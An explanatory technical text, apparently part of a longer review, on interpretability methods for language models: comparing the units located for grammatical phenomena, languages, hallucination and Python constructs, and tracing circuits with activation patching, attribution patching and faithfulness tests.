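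Self-repair differs from ordinary redundancy because the backup is inactive in the intact network. A localiser applied to that network would find the main head but miss the backup, and ablating the main head would then make it seem unimportant because the backup takes over. Ablating both would show that the answer depends on the pair, but the researcher has to know about the backup to try this. One way to find it is to record the network's activity again after the first ablation and look for components that have changed.

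Some compensation happens without a backup component, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each module and before the output. Suppose one component's output has length 6 and the rest of the stream has length 8, at right angles to it, so the whole stream has length 10. Removing the component shrinks the stream to 8, and rescaling then enlarges what remains by a quarter. If the component had supplied 4 of the 10 points in favour of the right answer, the other 6 would grow to 7.5, and the measured loss would be 2.5 points instead of 4.

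Researchers can detect such compensation by comparing how much a component adds directly to the right answer's score with how much the score drops when they remove the component. They can calculate the direct contribution in the intact network because the residual stream is a sum. If the drop is smaller than the direct contribution, something else has made up part of the loss. The comparison works best for components that write directly to the output. An early component may have most of its effect through later ones, so its direct contribution can be close to zero even when the network depends on it.

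## Comparing the units found for many categories

Ablating the units found by one localiser shows how much one ability depends on them, but not which other abilities do too. To look for shared units, one can run a separate localiser for each of many categories and count how many selected units each pair of categories has in common. For example, a unit selected for both subject–verb agreement and pronoun agreement may do something that both require.

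### The chance level and the ceiling

The sets of units found for two unrelated categories still overlap a little by chance. If each set is a random share p of all N units, any given unit is in both with probability p². The sets then have about p²N units in common, which is a share p of each set. For example, two random sets that each contain 1% of the units share about 1% of their members.

If two sets each contain 1% of the units, or 1,310 units, they would share about 13 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. An overlap of 26 units, or 2% of each set, is already far above chance, so a statistically significant overlap can still mean that the sets are almost entirely different.

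Two sets also rarely overlap completely, because the selection is noisy. If a researcher runs the same localiser twice on different inputs, some units near the cut-off will make one set and miss the other. The overlap between these two sets is the ceiling, which is roughly the most that two different categories can be expected to share. Suppose two categories share 40% of their units. If each category's own set recurs at 90%, many of the differences between the categories are real. If it recurs at only 45%, the categories are almost indistinguishable. A simple way to put both cases on one scale is

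(overlap − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

which gives 0.44 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

### Sixty-seven points of grammar

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applies this design to BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. BLiMP covers 67 grammatical phenomena in 12 categories, with 1,000 pairs per phenomenon. The researchers located the top 1% of units for every phenomenon in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

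To estimate the ceiling on overlap, they split each phenomenon's pairs into two halves and ran the localiser on each half. The two resulting sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, with a median of about 82%. The comparisons between phenomena used all 1,000 pairs, so their true ceiling is probably slightly higher.

A ceiling from too few inputs can be misleading. The researchers also located subject–verb agreement units with another collection that has only 40 pairs, or 20 in each half. The units found with the two halves agreed less with each other than the units from this collection agreed with those from BLiMP, so the ceiling was lower than the agreement it was supposed to limit.

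The 67 phenomena make 2,211 pairs. The largest overlap was 86%, between two tests of determiner-noun agreement, one that changes the noun and one that changes the determiner. Some pairs shared almost no units. For six of the 12 categories, the table shows the average overlap between phenomena within the category and their average overlap with phenomena in all the other categories.

| Category | Example of an error | Within the category | With other categories |
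|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | "these book" | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject–verb agreement | "the keys is" | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement | "the girl hurt himself" | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Argument structure | "Ann disappeared the book" | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Quantifiers | "there was every dog outside" | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Irregular forms | "the broke vase" | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The three agreement categories have the highest overlaps, but these figures partly reflect how finely BLiMP divides its material. Eight of the 67 phenomena are versions of determiner–noun agreement, some differing only in whether an adjective comes before the noun. Unsurprisingly, a model uses many of the same units for all eight. Anaphor agreement has only two phenomena, gender and number, so its figure comes from a single pair.

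Each kind of agreement shared 15% to 23% of its units with the other two kinds, but only 6% to 8% with the rest of the grammar. On the scale above, an overlap of 22% is about a quarter of the way from chance to the ceiling. Different kinds of agreement therefore share some units in these models, but most of the units for any one kind are not shared with the others.

For quantifiers and irregular forms, the units found for phenomena in the same category overlapped no more than those for phenomena in different categories. These categories come from linguistic theory, and the models do not appear to group the phenomena the same way, at least in the units that a contrast can find.

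#### Other languages

The researchers repeated the search in one of the models, Gemma, with Russian and Chinese sentence pairs. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units with each other and 16% to 19% with other phenomena, which is the same pattern as in English but weaker.

The Chinese results give less support to the claim that different kinds of agreement share units. Chinese puts a word called a classifier between a number and a noun, and the classifier has to suit the noun's meaning. The units for this kind of agreement overlapped by 0.5% with those for other kinds, which is below chance, and by 2.1% with those for phenomena unrelated to agreement. The two kinds of pronoun agreement overlapped with other kinds of agreement by 2.1% and 2.5%. Agreement between a classifier and a noun depends more on meaning than on grammatical form, so a model may process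 it differently from subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are".

Agreement units in Russian and English overlapped by 10%, compared with 2.2% for Chinese and English. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72%, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Related languages also tend to have similar words and often the same script, so similar grammar may not be the only reason they share units.

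### What the agreement units respond to

The researchers checked whether something other than grammar could explain the overlap. In one control, they took only the grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. Units selected from two halves of this material overlapped by 1.03%, almost exactly the chance level. The t-test is therefore unlikely to pick the same units regardless of the labels, for example because their activity is unusually large.

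The control cannot rule out an effect of wording. Suppose the correct sentences in two phenomena ended in a plural noun more often than the incorrect ones. Units that respond to plural nouns would then appear in both sets. Random labels spread the plural nouns evenly over the two groups, so the control would still give 1%.

Another control tested whether the units respond to any unexpected word. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in the grammatical sentences with one of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units found with these pairs overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. Because this is somewhat lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, the researchers conclude that the units respond mainly to syntax. However, it is well above the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and the rest of the grammar, and close to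 the 15% overlap between anaphor agreement and the other two kinds, so some of the "agreement" units may respond to any word that does not fit.

The units' position in the model also affects how much overlap to expect by chance. When the researchers searched the outputs of the attention and MLP modules separately, they found the units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement concentrated in the final layers. If two 1% sets both lay in the last quarter of a model, each would make up 4% of the units there, so they would overlap by about 4% by chance. If both lay in a single block out of 32, they would overlap by about 32%. Concentration in the final layers could therefore explain an overlap of 22% only if it were extreme. Drawing random sets with the same number of units in each block as the real sets would give a fairer chance level.

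#### The ablation results

Zeroing the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Two models account for much of this difference. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of 3.9 in the other five models, including a drop of 0.8 in DeepSeek.

The advantage over random units also shrank in two further tests. Removing 5% of units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points for the located units and 12.7 for random ones. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8 points. This version of mean ablation set every chosen unit to the average over all units in the model, rather than to its own average. The overall average was almost zero in five of the seven models, so for those five the test nearly repeated zero ablation and provides little evidence about whether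 each unit's usual level matters.

Phenomena whose units recurred more reliably did not have units that were more important to the model. Across the 67 phenomena, the overlap between the two halves had a correlation of only 0.16 with the damage from ablation, which was not significant. A localiser can therefore find the same units every time even if ablating them does little damage.

The researchers tested each set of units only on the phenomenon it came from. A direct test of sharing would remove the units for determiner–noun agreement and measure accuracy on subject–verb agreement. It could then compare the effect of removing the units in both sets with that of removing an equal number in only one. The researchers describe their overlap analysis as mainly correlational and call for further interventions on the shared units.

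### Neurons for English and Chinese

Tang and colleagues used the same idea earlier, in 2024, to find language-specific neurons. The sets they selected for different languages had few neurons in common, partly because they had already used an entropy score to exclude widely shared neurons.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tests whether removing such neurons harms one language more than another in 17 models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ranked neurons on 32 English and 32 Chinese sentences, set the highest-ranked ones to zero, and measured the rise in prediction error on 12 more sentences in each language. Their main ranking multiplied each neuron's activity by how sensitive the prediction error was to that activity. Like the score of Han and colleagues, this estimates the neuron's effect on the output.

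Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the average surprisal per token by 10.7 nats on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 nats on an English one. A rise of 10.7 nats means that the model gave each correct token a probability about 44,000 times smaller on average.

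The researchers then ranked neurons by the difference in their activity between the two languages and repeated the test in nine of the models. The Chinese neurons passed in seven models, and the English neurons also passed in seven. The paper describes this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but the equal counts suggest that the asymmetry disappeared. The conclusion about English depended on which ranking the researchers used.

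The original asymmetry could also arise if one language is more easily disrupted than the other. Suppose that almost any damage to a model raises its error on Chinese by 3 more than its error on English, and that damaging either language's neurons raises the error on that language by a further 2. The measured effect on a set's own language, relative to the other language, would then be 5 for the Chinese neurons and −1 for the English neurons. Adding the two figures cancels the general difference between the languages and leaves 4.

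The researchers found that this sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, so the two sets of neurons differ in their relative effects on the two languages. The sum does not show that each set matters most to its own language, although the researchers interpret it that way. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were +8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English, a sum of +4.6, but removing the English neurons still hurt Chinese more than English.

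In the same paper, the researchers also ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the numbers 1 to 40. They found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily as the number increased, because linear correlation gives a low score to neurons whose activity peaks at an intermediate number. When they used a rule that also allowed curves, they found neurons that peaked this way in every model, and these made up as much as 43% of the 30 best-ranked neurons in one of them.

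### Safety, helpfulness and hallucination

Researchers have also compared neurons for behaviours that are much harder to define than a language. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues that looked for "safety neurons", whose activity is linked to whether a model responds safely. Chen and colleagues found much the same neurons in repeated trials. These overlapped significantly with the neurons linked to helpfulness, although the pattern of activity across the shared neurons differed.

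Measuring the overlap between sets of units does not capture such patterns. As in the earlier example of two concepts rotated by 45 degrees, the same units can carry two perpendicular patterns that the network keeps separate. The sets could therefore overlap because the concepts share a mechanism or because the same neurons carry two separate codes. Comparing the directions of the patterns would help to tell these apart, as would changing activity along one of them and measuring both behaviours.

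#### Neurons that predict false answers

In a 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues claimed that a very small set of MLP neurons both predicts and influences whether a language model will hallucinate, or give an answer that the facts do not support. Cavus and colleagues tested this claim in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model answered correctly every time or never. They then trained a classifier with an L1 penalty on the activity of 348,160 neurons to distinguish the two groups.

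The classifier needed no more than ten neurons in any test. For Gemma, the classifier ranked a false answer as more suspect than a correct one 81% of the time for general trivia, 97% for biomedical questions and 63% for questions typed into a web search engine, compared with 50% for guessing. So a few neurons could predict many of the errors, as Gao and colleagues had claimed.

However, the classifier could have chosen other neurons. Of the 22 neurons it selected across the three Gemma tests, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had left out. An L1 penalty tends to keep one member of a group of correlated neurons and drop the rest, as happened with the decoders in Cox and Rogers' simulation. When Cavus and colleagues switched to an L2 penalty, which spreads the weight over the whole group, at most a quarter of the original neurons ranked near the top.

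They also repeated the selection on resampled data and compared the sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity averaged 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions. These figures are ceilings, and may be slightly too high because resampled datasets share many examples.

The trivia set of ten neurons and the biomedical set of eight had four neurons in common, compared with about 0.0002 expected by chance. Their Jaccard similarity of 0.29 is well over half the ceiling for trivia, so the two sets are more alike than they appear from the raw figure. The trivia and web sets shared one neuron, and the biomedical and web sets shared none.

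The classifiers appear to have used related information despite the lack of overlap. The one trained on web questions scored 81% on biomedical questions, compared with 70% on web questions in the same series of runs. Many neurons carry similar information, so two classifiers can use different neurons to detect much the same thing. Low overlap between sets selected with an L1 penalty is therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

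The evidence that the neurons cause hallucinations is also weak. Gemma answered 49.6% of trivia questions correctly when intact, 47.2% with the selected neurons switched off and 48.2% with random neurons from the same layers switched off. Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect, but they tested the drop in accuracy against the intact model, not against the model with random neurons switched off. If the selected neurons promoted false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell both when the researchers switched them off and when they doubled the neurons' activity.

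### Python constructs and the choice of baseline

Two sets of natural sentences are difficult to match because sentences differ in so many ways. Computer code is easier to control because a program can generate it and label every part. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used such code to measure the neurons for Python constructs, such as loops and built-in functions, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code.

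For the word "for", one set of inputs contained real loops, and the matching set had the same word in another role, such as in a comment or as part of a name. A generator filled in the surrounding code at the rates it had measured in about 253,000 Python files. For each neuron, Wilam averaged the activity at the word "for" over each set and took the difference. He divided this difference by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position to get a score. He kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores (7,373 neurons) and repeated the procedure with newly generated code.

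This gives a chance level of 5% and a ceiling for every construct. The ceiling for loops was 87%. Python also uses "for" inside a list, for example to list the squares of some numbers, and the neurons found for this use overlapped with the loop neurons by 25% to 27%. A loop at the start of a line and an indented loop do the same job, but the model reads their first words as different tokens. The neurons for these two overlapped by 49%, with a ceiling of about 84%. On the scale used earlier, the overlap is about 0.25 for constructs that share a word and about 0.56 for those that share a job. The overlap depended more on the job than on the word, but neither fully explained it.

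Wilam built 188 constructs, of which 169 were suitable for comparison, giving 14,196 pairs. When he grouped constructs by how many neurons they shared, the groups separated elements of Python's grammar from built-in names, and separated the built-in names into errors, warnings, functions and types. The groups did not match most of the divisions in Python's grammar, such as the one between statements and expressions.

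Some of the largest overlaps between a statement and a built-in function were in pairs with similar purposes, such as the "global" statement and the "globals" function. These two words are also spelled almost the same, so the overlap could come from the spelling, the purpose or both.

#### A network that has learned nothing

Wilam also ran the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. Two sets of neurons for the same construct overlapped by 28%, far more than the 5% expected by chance. By the first saved version of the trained model, the overlap had risen to 84%. A random network still responds in a fixed way to particular words and their surroundings, so similar inputs activate similar neurons. The inputs alone can therefore produce an overlap above chance, which makes an untrained copy of the network a more realistic baseline than chance.

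#### Which neurons get named

Changing the definition of ordinary activity affected the results more than generating new code did. Wilam measured each neuron's usual spread separately for 20 kinds of position, based on token type and how far through the code the token came. Suppose a neuron varies by only 0.1 at keywords such as "for" but by 1.0 over all tokens. A response of 0.5 to loops then scores 5 using the keyword spread but only 0.5 using the overall spread, so the neuron may drop out of the set when the overall spread is used.

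When Wilam measured the spread over broader kinds of position, the new sets overlapped with the originals by a median of 73% to 87%, depending on the version. The overlap was below the ceiling for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs. Changing the proportions of different kinds of surrounding code also typically moved the scores more than twice as far as a repeat draw did.

For eight statements that contain other code, such as loops and "if" statements, the surrounding code still differed between the two sets of generated inputs by more than Wilam had planned. Correcting this for the "with" statement changed its scores more than five times as much as a repeat draw did, and changed which neurons were selected. The same correction hardly changed the selection for loops.

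Wilam also removed the selected neurons for 16 constructs at points where Python's grammar fixes the next token. By the end of the main training run, this raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did, and the increase was larger for 14 of the 16 constructs. However, the neurons selected for loops were concentrated among those also selected for many other constructs. If the other sets are similar, removing one may damage the model's handling of code in general. Removing another construct's neurons would be a stricter comparison than removing random ones. Wilam notes that the results, which all come from a single model, still need to be repeated in another.

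### From overlap to a shared function

Neurons that belong to many sets raise the overlap between all categories. Suppose that a tenth of a model's neurons each belong to a quarter of the 5% sets, and the other neurons fill the remaining places evenly. Two unrelated categories would then share about 14% of their neurons instead of 5%. The average overlap across all pairs is therefore a better baseline than chance for judging whether two categories are specially connected. The English agreement results meet this standard, because different kinds of agreement overlap with each other two to three times as much as they do with other grammar.

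The design of the contrasts can also create overlap or prevent it. If one localiser compares French with random characters and another compares Python with random characters, both will select units that respond to any meaningful text. The overlap will then be large even if the model handles French and Python in quite different ways. If one localiser instead selects units more active on French than on Python, and the other selects the reverse, no unit can be in both sets, even if the model uses almost all the same units for both languages.

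When two localisers share the same control inputs, the units they select overlap even if the responses are only noise. A unit that happens to respond weakly to the control inputs scores higher in both localisers. With noise alone and input sets of equal size, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the top 1% of each list overlap by about 13%. The agreement study avoids this because it uses different sentences for each phenomenon.

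An outlier unit with a small but reliable difference in every contrast would also appear in every set. Repeating the comparison without outliers would show how much of the overlap comes from them.

These comparisons cannot find a unit that is equally active in every condition. The agreement study found no unit that belonged to all 67 sets in any model, and its researchers take this as evidence against general units for syntax. But every contrast was between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A model has to work out a sentence's structure before it can detect an error, so units that do this may be equally active on both kinds of sentence and appear in none of the sets.

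Belonging to all 67 sets is also a very strict requirement for units that respond to errors. A unit with a 95% chance of being in each set, independently of the others, would be in all 67 only about 3% of the time. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, belonged to 52 sets, which would practically never happen by chance. That unit may well detect errors or unexpected words in general. Finding units that build sentence structure would require a different comparison, such as between sentences and lists of unconnected words, or between complex and simple sentences.

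## Tracing circuits with paired inputs

Circuit tracing measures how units affect the network's output and how they are connected, which the overlap between two sets of units does not show. A researcher gives the network two inputs that differ in one detail, copies activity from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. The parts with the largest effects form a circuit, a small subgraph of the network that reproduces its behaviour on a task when the researcher ablates or corrupts everything else.

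### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

One common test task is subject–verb agreement. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb such as "are", and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". The measure of performance, m, is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. Suppose m is 0.6 on the clean input and −0.4 on the corrupted one. Activation patching then has four steps:

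1. Run the network on the corrupted input and save the activity of every component.
2. Run it on the clean input, but replace the activity of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved activity.
3. Let all later components respond to the change, and measure m again.
4. Repeat this for every component.

If patching a head lowers m from 0.6 to 0.45, the head has an effect of −0.15. If m stays at 0.6, the verb doesn't depend on whether the head has its "keys" or "key" activity.

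*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls copying corrupted activity into the clean run noising, and copying clean activity into the corrupted run denoising. Noising tests whether the network needs a component's clean activity, and denoising tests whether that activity is enough to restore the behaviour. The results can differ. If the network needs two heads together to produce the right verb, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either head is enough, noising one changes nothing, while denoising either restores the behaviour. Noising can therefore miss redundant components, including those involved in self-repair.

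A circuit also specifies which components affect each other. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's contribution to another component's input and leave the rest alone. This method, called path patching, can show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head. But there are many connections, or edges, to test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

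### Estimating the effects with attribution patching

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge without patching them one at a time. The score for an edge is

score = (z′ − z) · ∇m

Here z is the output of the component at the start of the edge on the clean input, and z′ is its output on the corrupted input. The gradient ∇m measures how sensitive m is to each number in the input of the component at the end of the edge. The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results.

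Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, which change from (1.0, 0.5) on "keys" to (−1.0, 0.5) on "key". If the gradient is (0.1, 3.0), the score is −2.0 × 0.1 + 0 × 3.0 = −0.2, so patching this edge should lower m by about 0.2. The second number is the same on both inputs, so it adds nothing to the score, even though m is 30 times as sensitive to it as to the first.

The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients. Han and colleagues used the same calculation to score individual MLP neurons.

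The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between the two inputs. Suppose m rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower m by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is also zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two inputs, a method called integrated gradients. If five blends put the activation at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others. The average gradient is 0.2, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, which is closer to the true change of −1. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits found this way were at least as faithful as those found with the simpler score, though circuits based on exact patching were sometimes better than both.

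### Testing whether a circuit is faithful

Once every edge has a score, the researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign so that the circuit includes edges that work against the right answer. To test the circuit, the researcher runs the network on the clean input but sends corrupted activity through every edge outside the circuit. The input to each component is then

Σ z (edges in the circuit) + Σ z′ (edges outside it)

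If m_C is the performance in this test and m_∅ is the performance on the corrupted input alone, then

faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

In the agreement example, a circuit that reaches 0.45 has a faithfulness of (0.45 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85. A value above 1 means the circuit leaves out edges that normally make performance worse.

A circuit can contain nearly all the right parts and still fail this test. Suppose the information about "keys" travels along a single chain of ten edges. A circuit with nine of them contains 90% of the true circuit, but its faithfulness is zero, because the missing edge passes on the information for "key" instead. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, both scoring methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with the components of circuits already found by direct intervention, but one method's circuits were more faithful.

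### What both inputs share

Circuit tracing can find some hubs that a localiser misses. A head that copies names may be equally active, on average, in novels and in court judgments, so a localiser that compares the two would miss it. But if one input contains "Mary" and the other "Alice", the head's output differs between them, and patching can detect the head's effect.

However, paired inputs can reveal only components whose activity differs between them. If a component has the same activity on both, z′ − z is zero and so is its score. Exact patching also gives zero, because it replaces the activity with an identical copy. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that names the country led by Angela Merkel or Joe Biden. Patching between the two prompts can find components that distinguish the leaders, but not ones that only represent that the answer should be a country.

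The faithfulness test does not reveal the omission. Suppose one component of the agreement network detects that a verb should come next. Its activity is the same after "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and removing it would divide every verb's probability by ten. On the clean input, plural verbs have a probability of 0.7 and singular ones 0.1, so m is 0.6. Without the component, the probabilities would be 0.07 and 0.01, and m would be 0.06.

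Patching nevertheless gives this component a score of zero, so the circuit excludes it. During the faithfulness test, the component receives its corrupted activity, which is identical to its clean activity, so it still raises the probability of verbs. The circuit can therefore reach a faithfulness of 1 without a component that accounts for 90% of m. The test shows that the circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is processing a very similar sentence, not that it can do the task alone.

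The performance measure can also cause researchers to miss the component. Many studies use the difference between two logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. This difference depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Removing the component would leave that ratio at 7 to 1, so the logit difference would not change.

#### Ways to reveal a shared component

A researcher can reveal such a component by replacing its activity with something other than its activity on "The key on the cabinet", but each possible replacement has a drawback.

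| Replacement activity | What it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| From "The key on the cabinet" | Components that respond to the number of the subject | Misses whatever the two sentences share |
| From "The keys on the old" | Components that register whether a verb or a noun comes next | Misses components that respond only to number |
| From five random words | Components involved in almost any aspect of the sentence | Does not show which aspect each component responds to |
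| Average over many agreement sentences | Components whose activity varies between these sentences | Misses a component with constant activity |
| Average over varied text | Components whose activity here differs from their usual level | Can create combinations that never occur naturally |
| Zero | Components whose constant level matters | Can disrupt later components, especially if it removes outlier units |

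Mean ablation can therefore still miss the component. If the average comes from other agreement sentences, in which a verb always comes next, the component keeps its usual activity and the ablation doesn't reveal its role. The average has to include text where something other than a verb follows. The circuit will then probably grow, because it has to include the components whose activity the corrupted sentence used to supply.

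Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when looking for a circuit and a wide range of corrupted inputs when confirming it. The confirmation inputs should vary every property the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. Researchers can only deliberately vary properties they have thought of, so it is a good idea to include some unrelated text as well.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the measure of performance could lead to different conclusions about the same model. The paper recommends replacing words with other words rather than adding random noise to their representations, because the noise may push the model into states it does not normally enter.

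### Circuits for ten tasks

In 2025, Hanna and colleagues used circuits to test whether language models separate the form of language from its use, as some neuroscientists believe the brain does. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral and OLMo. Five "formal" tasks tested grammar and word knowledge, such as subject–verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and the plural of an invented word. Five "functional" tasks tested abilities such as recalling a capital city, tracking which object is in which box, and choosing a year later than a given one.

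For each task, they used integrated gradients to score the edges on 500 examples and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the largest, for a task about the colours of objects, contained 3.00%.

They measured overlap by the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of edges, and cross-task faithfulness by running one task's circuit on another task.

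| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The median overlap between all pairs of tasks was 0.11. For two circuits of equal size, this means they share about 20% of their edges. Two random circuits that each contained 2% of the edges would have an overlap of only about 0.01, so the overlaps are far above this simple chance level. Differences in size also limit the overlap, since a circuit with 0.71% of the edges can overlap with one that has 3.00% by at most 0.24. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country of a given capital had an overlap of just 0.43.

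The formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the functional tasks, so the edge overlap is little evidence for a single language network. Cross-task faithfulness separates the two groups more clearly. Grouping tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks in one cluster, apart from the functional tasks. The separation was even clearer when the circuits were built from whole components or from single coordinates of each component's output. But a formal task's circuit that recovers at least 85% of performance on its own task recovers a median of only about 11% on another formal task.

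#### Why the two measures differ

Pairs of tasks with the same overlap can have very different cross-task faithfulness, because overlap counts every edge equally, whereas cross-task faithfulness depends on how much the shared edges contribute and whether they connect. For example, if two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. One circuit may do part of the other's task if the shared edges form a complete path for information about singular and plural, but it may do none of it if they are scattered pieces of different paths.

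Hanna and colleagues prefer cross-task faithfulness for this reason, but it has weaknesses too. Larger circuits often perform other tasks better simply because they contain more of the model. A circuit can also score well on another task because it leaves out components that normally work against the right answer.

#### What the circuits share

Every circuit included all of its model's MLPs, and most of the edges shared by all tasks ran from one MLP to another. These edges spanned the full depth of the models, so they are not confined to an early stage that recognises words. Removing them from the comparison at least halved each circuit, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

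This "MLP backbone" could be a hub, but its presence in every circuit is weak evidence of a shared function, because one MLP contains thousands of neurons and different tasks could use different ones. In the circuits made of single coordinates, the overlap between tasks was generally quite low.

Some of the overlap might have come from the wording, since even the functional tasks used sentences. To test this, the researchers added the two language-free tasks described earlier, symbolic sums and repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with those of the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, so shared language processing cannot explain all the overlap.

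The circuits may also leave out shared language processing, just as the earlier sets of agreement units could leave out units that work out sentence structure. The inputs in each pair differ only in a detail, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, or a person's gender. The low overlap between formal tasks is therefore evidence against a shared network for those details, but much weaker evidence against a shared network for the processing that every sentence uses.

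### The same attention heads in two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found much more sharing between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the coloured objects task, it reads a solved example and a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil.

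Path patching traced each circuit backwards from the output. In the circuit for names, some heads detect that "Robert" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to make later heads, called mover heads, attend less to "Robert". The mover heads then attend to "Matthew" and raise its score. A negative mover head lowers the score of the name it attends to.

For the colours, many of the same heads detect that "pencil" has appeared twice, and many of the same mover heads copy a colour. The main difference is in the middle of the circuit, where content gatherer heads carry information about the object in the question to the mover heads. This directs the mover heads towards the right answer rather than away from the wrong one. When the researchers blocked the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Blocking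 random heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the circuit for names, and three content gatherer heads were only in the circuit for colours. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two. The 78% figure is not directly comparable with Hanna and colleagues' overlaps, because it counts only heads, not MLPs or edges. In their five newer models, these two tasks and the box-tracking task had an average edge overlap of 0.27, well above the median for all tasks.

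#### Repairing the colour circuit

The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although its answer was always one of the three listed colours. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head to 78.1%.

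The higher accuracy is not a practical improvement to the model, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to make the intervention. Part of the gain was also expected, since the negative mover head directly lowers the score of any word it attends to. The response of the mover heads is better evidence of reuse. After the change, they attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection between inhibition and copying therefore works for colours as well as names, even though the model does not use it properly for colours without the intervention.

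#### How far the reuse extends

Not every task uses the same heads. A circuit for choosing a later year had 18 components and shared four with the colour circuit and three with the name circuit. A circuit for naming a capital city had 16 components, four of which were also in both the colour and name circuits. All four were mover heads, so these tasks had a similar final step but different earlier processing.

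The overlap also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect in each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But Merullo and colleagues found that four of the XL heads that were important for names also behaved as mover heads in the colour task. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job and rely on different ones in different tasks. Counting shared heads would then underestimate how similar the two processes are.

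*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites later work by Nainani and colleagues, who varied the prompts for the name task and found that the model reused the circuit with some additional edges. The paper warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting. In its own experiments, heads chosen with symbolic prompts also had some effect when the prompts were in ordinary language. But both kinds of prompt required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might weigh evidence in both cases or merely help produce the answer.

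### Attention heads with several roles

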